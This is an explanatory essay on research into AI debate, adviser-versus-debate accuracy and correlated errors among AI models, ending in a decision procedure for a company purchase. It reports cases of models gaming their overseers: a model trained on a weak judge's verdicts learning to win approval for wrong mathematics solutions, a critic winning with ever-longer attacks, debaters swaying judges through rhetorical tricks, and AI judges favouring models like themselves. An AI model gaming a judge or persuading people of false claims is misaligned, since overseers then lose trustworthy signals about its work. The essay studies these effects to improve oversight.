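*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The AI debaters could read the stories, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after questioning a single AI adviser. With AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy, whereas making the single adviser more persuasive reduced it. This is probably because a persuasive debater faces an equally persuasive opponent.

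In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. When the judge could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

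Later experiments tested people on questions outside their expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief.

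| Experiment and judges | Accuracy without advice | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Where the table gives two figures for accuracy without advice, the first is for single-adviser sessions and the second is for debates. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group began well below the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies could be due to chance. Debate seems to help people, but how much it helps varies a great deal with the task.

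Hearing an opponent helps partly because the opponent can point to evidence that an adviser would rather hide. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when people in an earlier experiment heard only one adviser, many of their mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

These comparisons favour debate because the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A real assistant is usually right more often than that. The COVID-19 figures allow a rough correction. People were right 84% of the time after hearing a single adviser who was right, and 37% after hearing one who was wrong. If q is the chance that the adviser is right:

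accuracy with a single adviser = 37% + 47% × q

This exceeds the 70% that people achieved with debate when q is above about 70%. If people trusted an adviser who is right 90% of the time as much as they trusted the one in the experiment, they would be right about 79% of the time. So the chief executive should not replace a reliable assistant's recommendation with a debate between two equally forceful cases. She can ask for the assistant's honest recommendation first, and then ask someone else to attack it.

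*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested an arrangement like this with AI judges on coding and logic problems. One model gave the answer it believed, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer less often after seeing the critic's opinion. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing.

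### When the better speaker wins

A debater can win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, a logical fallacy or a longer argument. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, even though the other side could reply. The study included only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary attempts may work less well.

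Speaking order mattered more than any trick. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% could tell which side had used a trick. Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though better judges may have been more likely to consider such evidence.

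The truth also has less of an advantage when the listener is unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own answers, AI models arguing one-to-one persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. The chief executive is therefore more exposed to false claims about long-term growth than about the competitor's customers, whom she knows well. An opponent can help there, provided it knows more about growth than she does.

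She could leave the verdict to another AI system, though the results for AI judges are less consistent than those for people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

Training on debates may help developers more than a single debate helps a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the training signal. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But an opponent can mislead the judge too, just as an adviser can. In early trials without a word limit, the critic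 wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time.

### What shared origins cost

Instead of staging a debate, the chief executive could ask three AI assistants and follow the majority. Suppose that each gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

But the assistants may have learned from the same articles. Suppose that half the time they all repeat one shared answer, which is wrong 20% of the time, and otherwise err independently:

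0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.104 = 0.152, or 15.2%

When assistants share an answer half the time, the extra ones provide only half the benefit. Adding more helps very little. The majority of 11 independent assistants would be wrong 1.2% of the time, but with this much sharing it would be wrong 10.6% of the time. The error rate can't fall below 10% however many assistants are added, because extra votes don't correct a mistake they all share.

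Unanimous advice also becomes much less reliable. When three independent assistants agree, they are wrong only 1.5% of the time (0.008 ÷ 0.52). If half their answers are shared, that rises to 13.7% (0.104 ÷ 0.76). She would see three matching recommendations in both cases, so she could easily mistake one shared opinion for three independent ones.

AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and co-authors, 2025) measured this using two public collections of test results and a set of résumé ratings. On one collection, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, but so did some from different companies with no known connection. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors. Goel and co-authors found in 2025 that models'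 mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they do not translate directly into the 50% in the example. Other tests show more directly how shared mistakes affect voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three small AI models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge at marking answers right or wrong.

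*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in a test had answered wrongly. Each question had nine wrong answers to choose from, yet all 37 models gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 of them agreed on a wrong answer to each of six others.

The chief executive should therefore pay more attention to a dissenting assistant's reasons than to the number of votes against it. She should also avoid requiring the assistants to agree. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of one AI model to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In discussions between such copies, those with the right answer gave in to a majority more often than those with the wrong answer did. In panels of different models, those with the wrong answer gave in more often, and discussion made the seven-member panels more accurate. Human judges did best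 when they voted separately after the debate.

### A procedure for the purchase

The chief executive can combine these findings in a procedure that takes a few days:

1. She chooses two AI assistants from different developers and asks each for a recommendation in a fresh session, without saying what she wants. If one recommends against the purchase, it should write the opposing case. If they agree, each can write both cases in separate sessions, so that the weaker writer does not always represent the same side.
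2. She gives each assistant the original accounts and contracts, but not the other's memo or the first assistant's valuation. A shared summary would give both the same mistakes.
3. One assistant argues for buying and the other for the best alternative on her list, such as building in-house. If the second argued only against buying, nobody would make the case for her other options. Both get the same time and the same word limit, and must point to a document for each factual claim.
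4. Each writes one short rebuttal that names the other's weakest important claim and says what evidence would settle it. More rounds are unlikely to be worth her time.
5. A colleague with no stake in the result runs the exchange and checks the quotations. Half the directors read the case for buying first, and the other half read the case against it first.
6. The directors write down their verdicts separately before they discuss them.

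Nobody has tested this whole procedure on a company purchase, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from questions with known answers. Assistants from different developers may still rely on the same planted forecast. If two memos agree on 3% growth and disagree about everything else, comparing them does not test the growth rate, so she should list the assumptions they share and check those herself.

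She also needs at least one person whose information did not come through an AI assistant, such as a sales manager who calls ten of the competitor's customers, chosen at random, before reading either memo. Suppose three assistants recommend buying and are wrong 13.7% of the time when they agree, as in the example. If a fourth assistant of the same kind also recommends buying, the chance that they are all wrong rises slightly, to 14.3%, because agreement among so many makes it more likely that they are repeating a shared answer. If the fourth recommendation comes from the sales manager, who is also wrong 20% of the time but for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to 3.8%.
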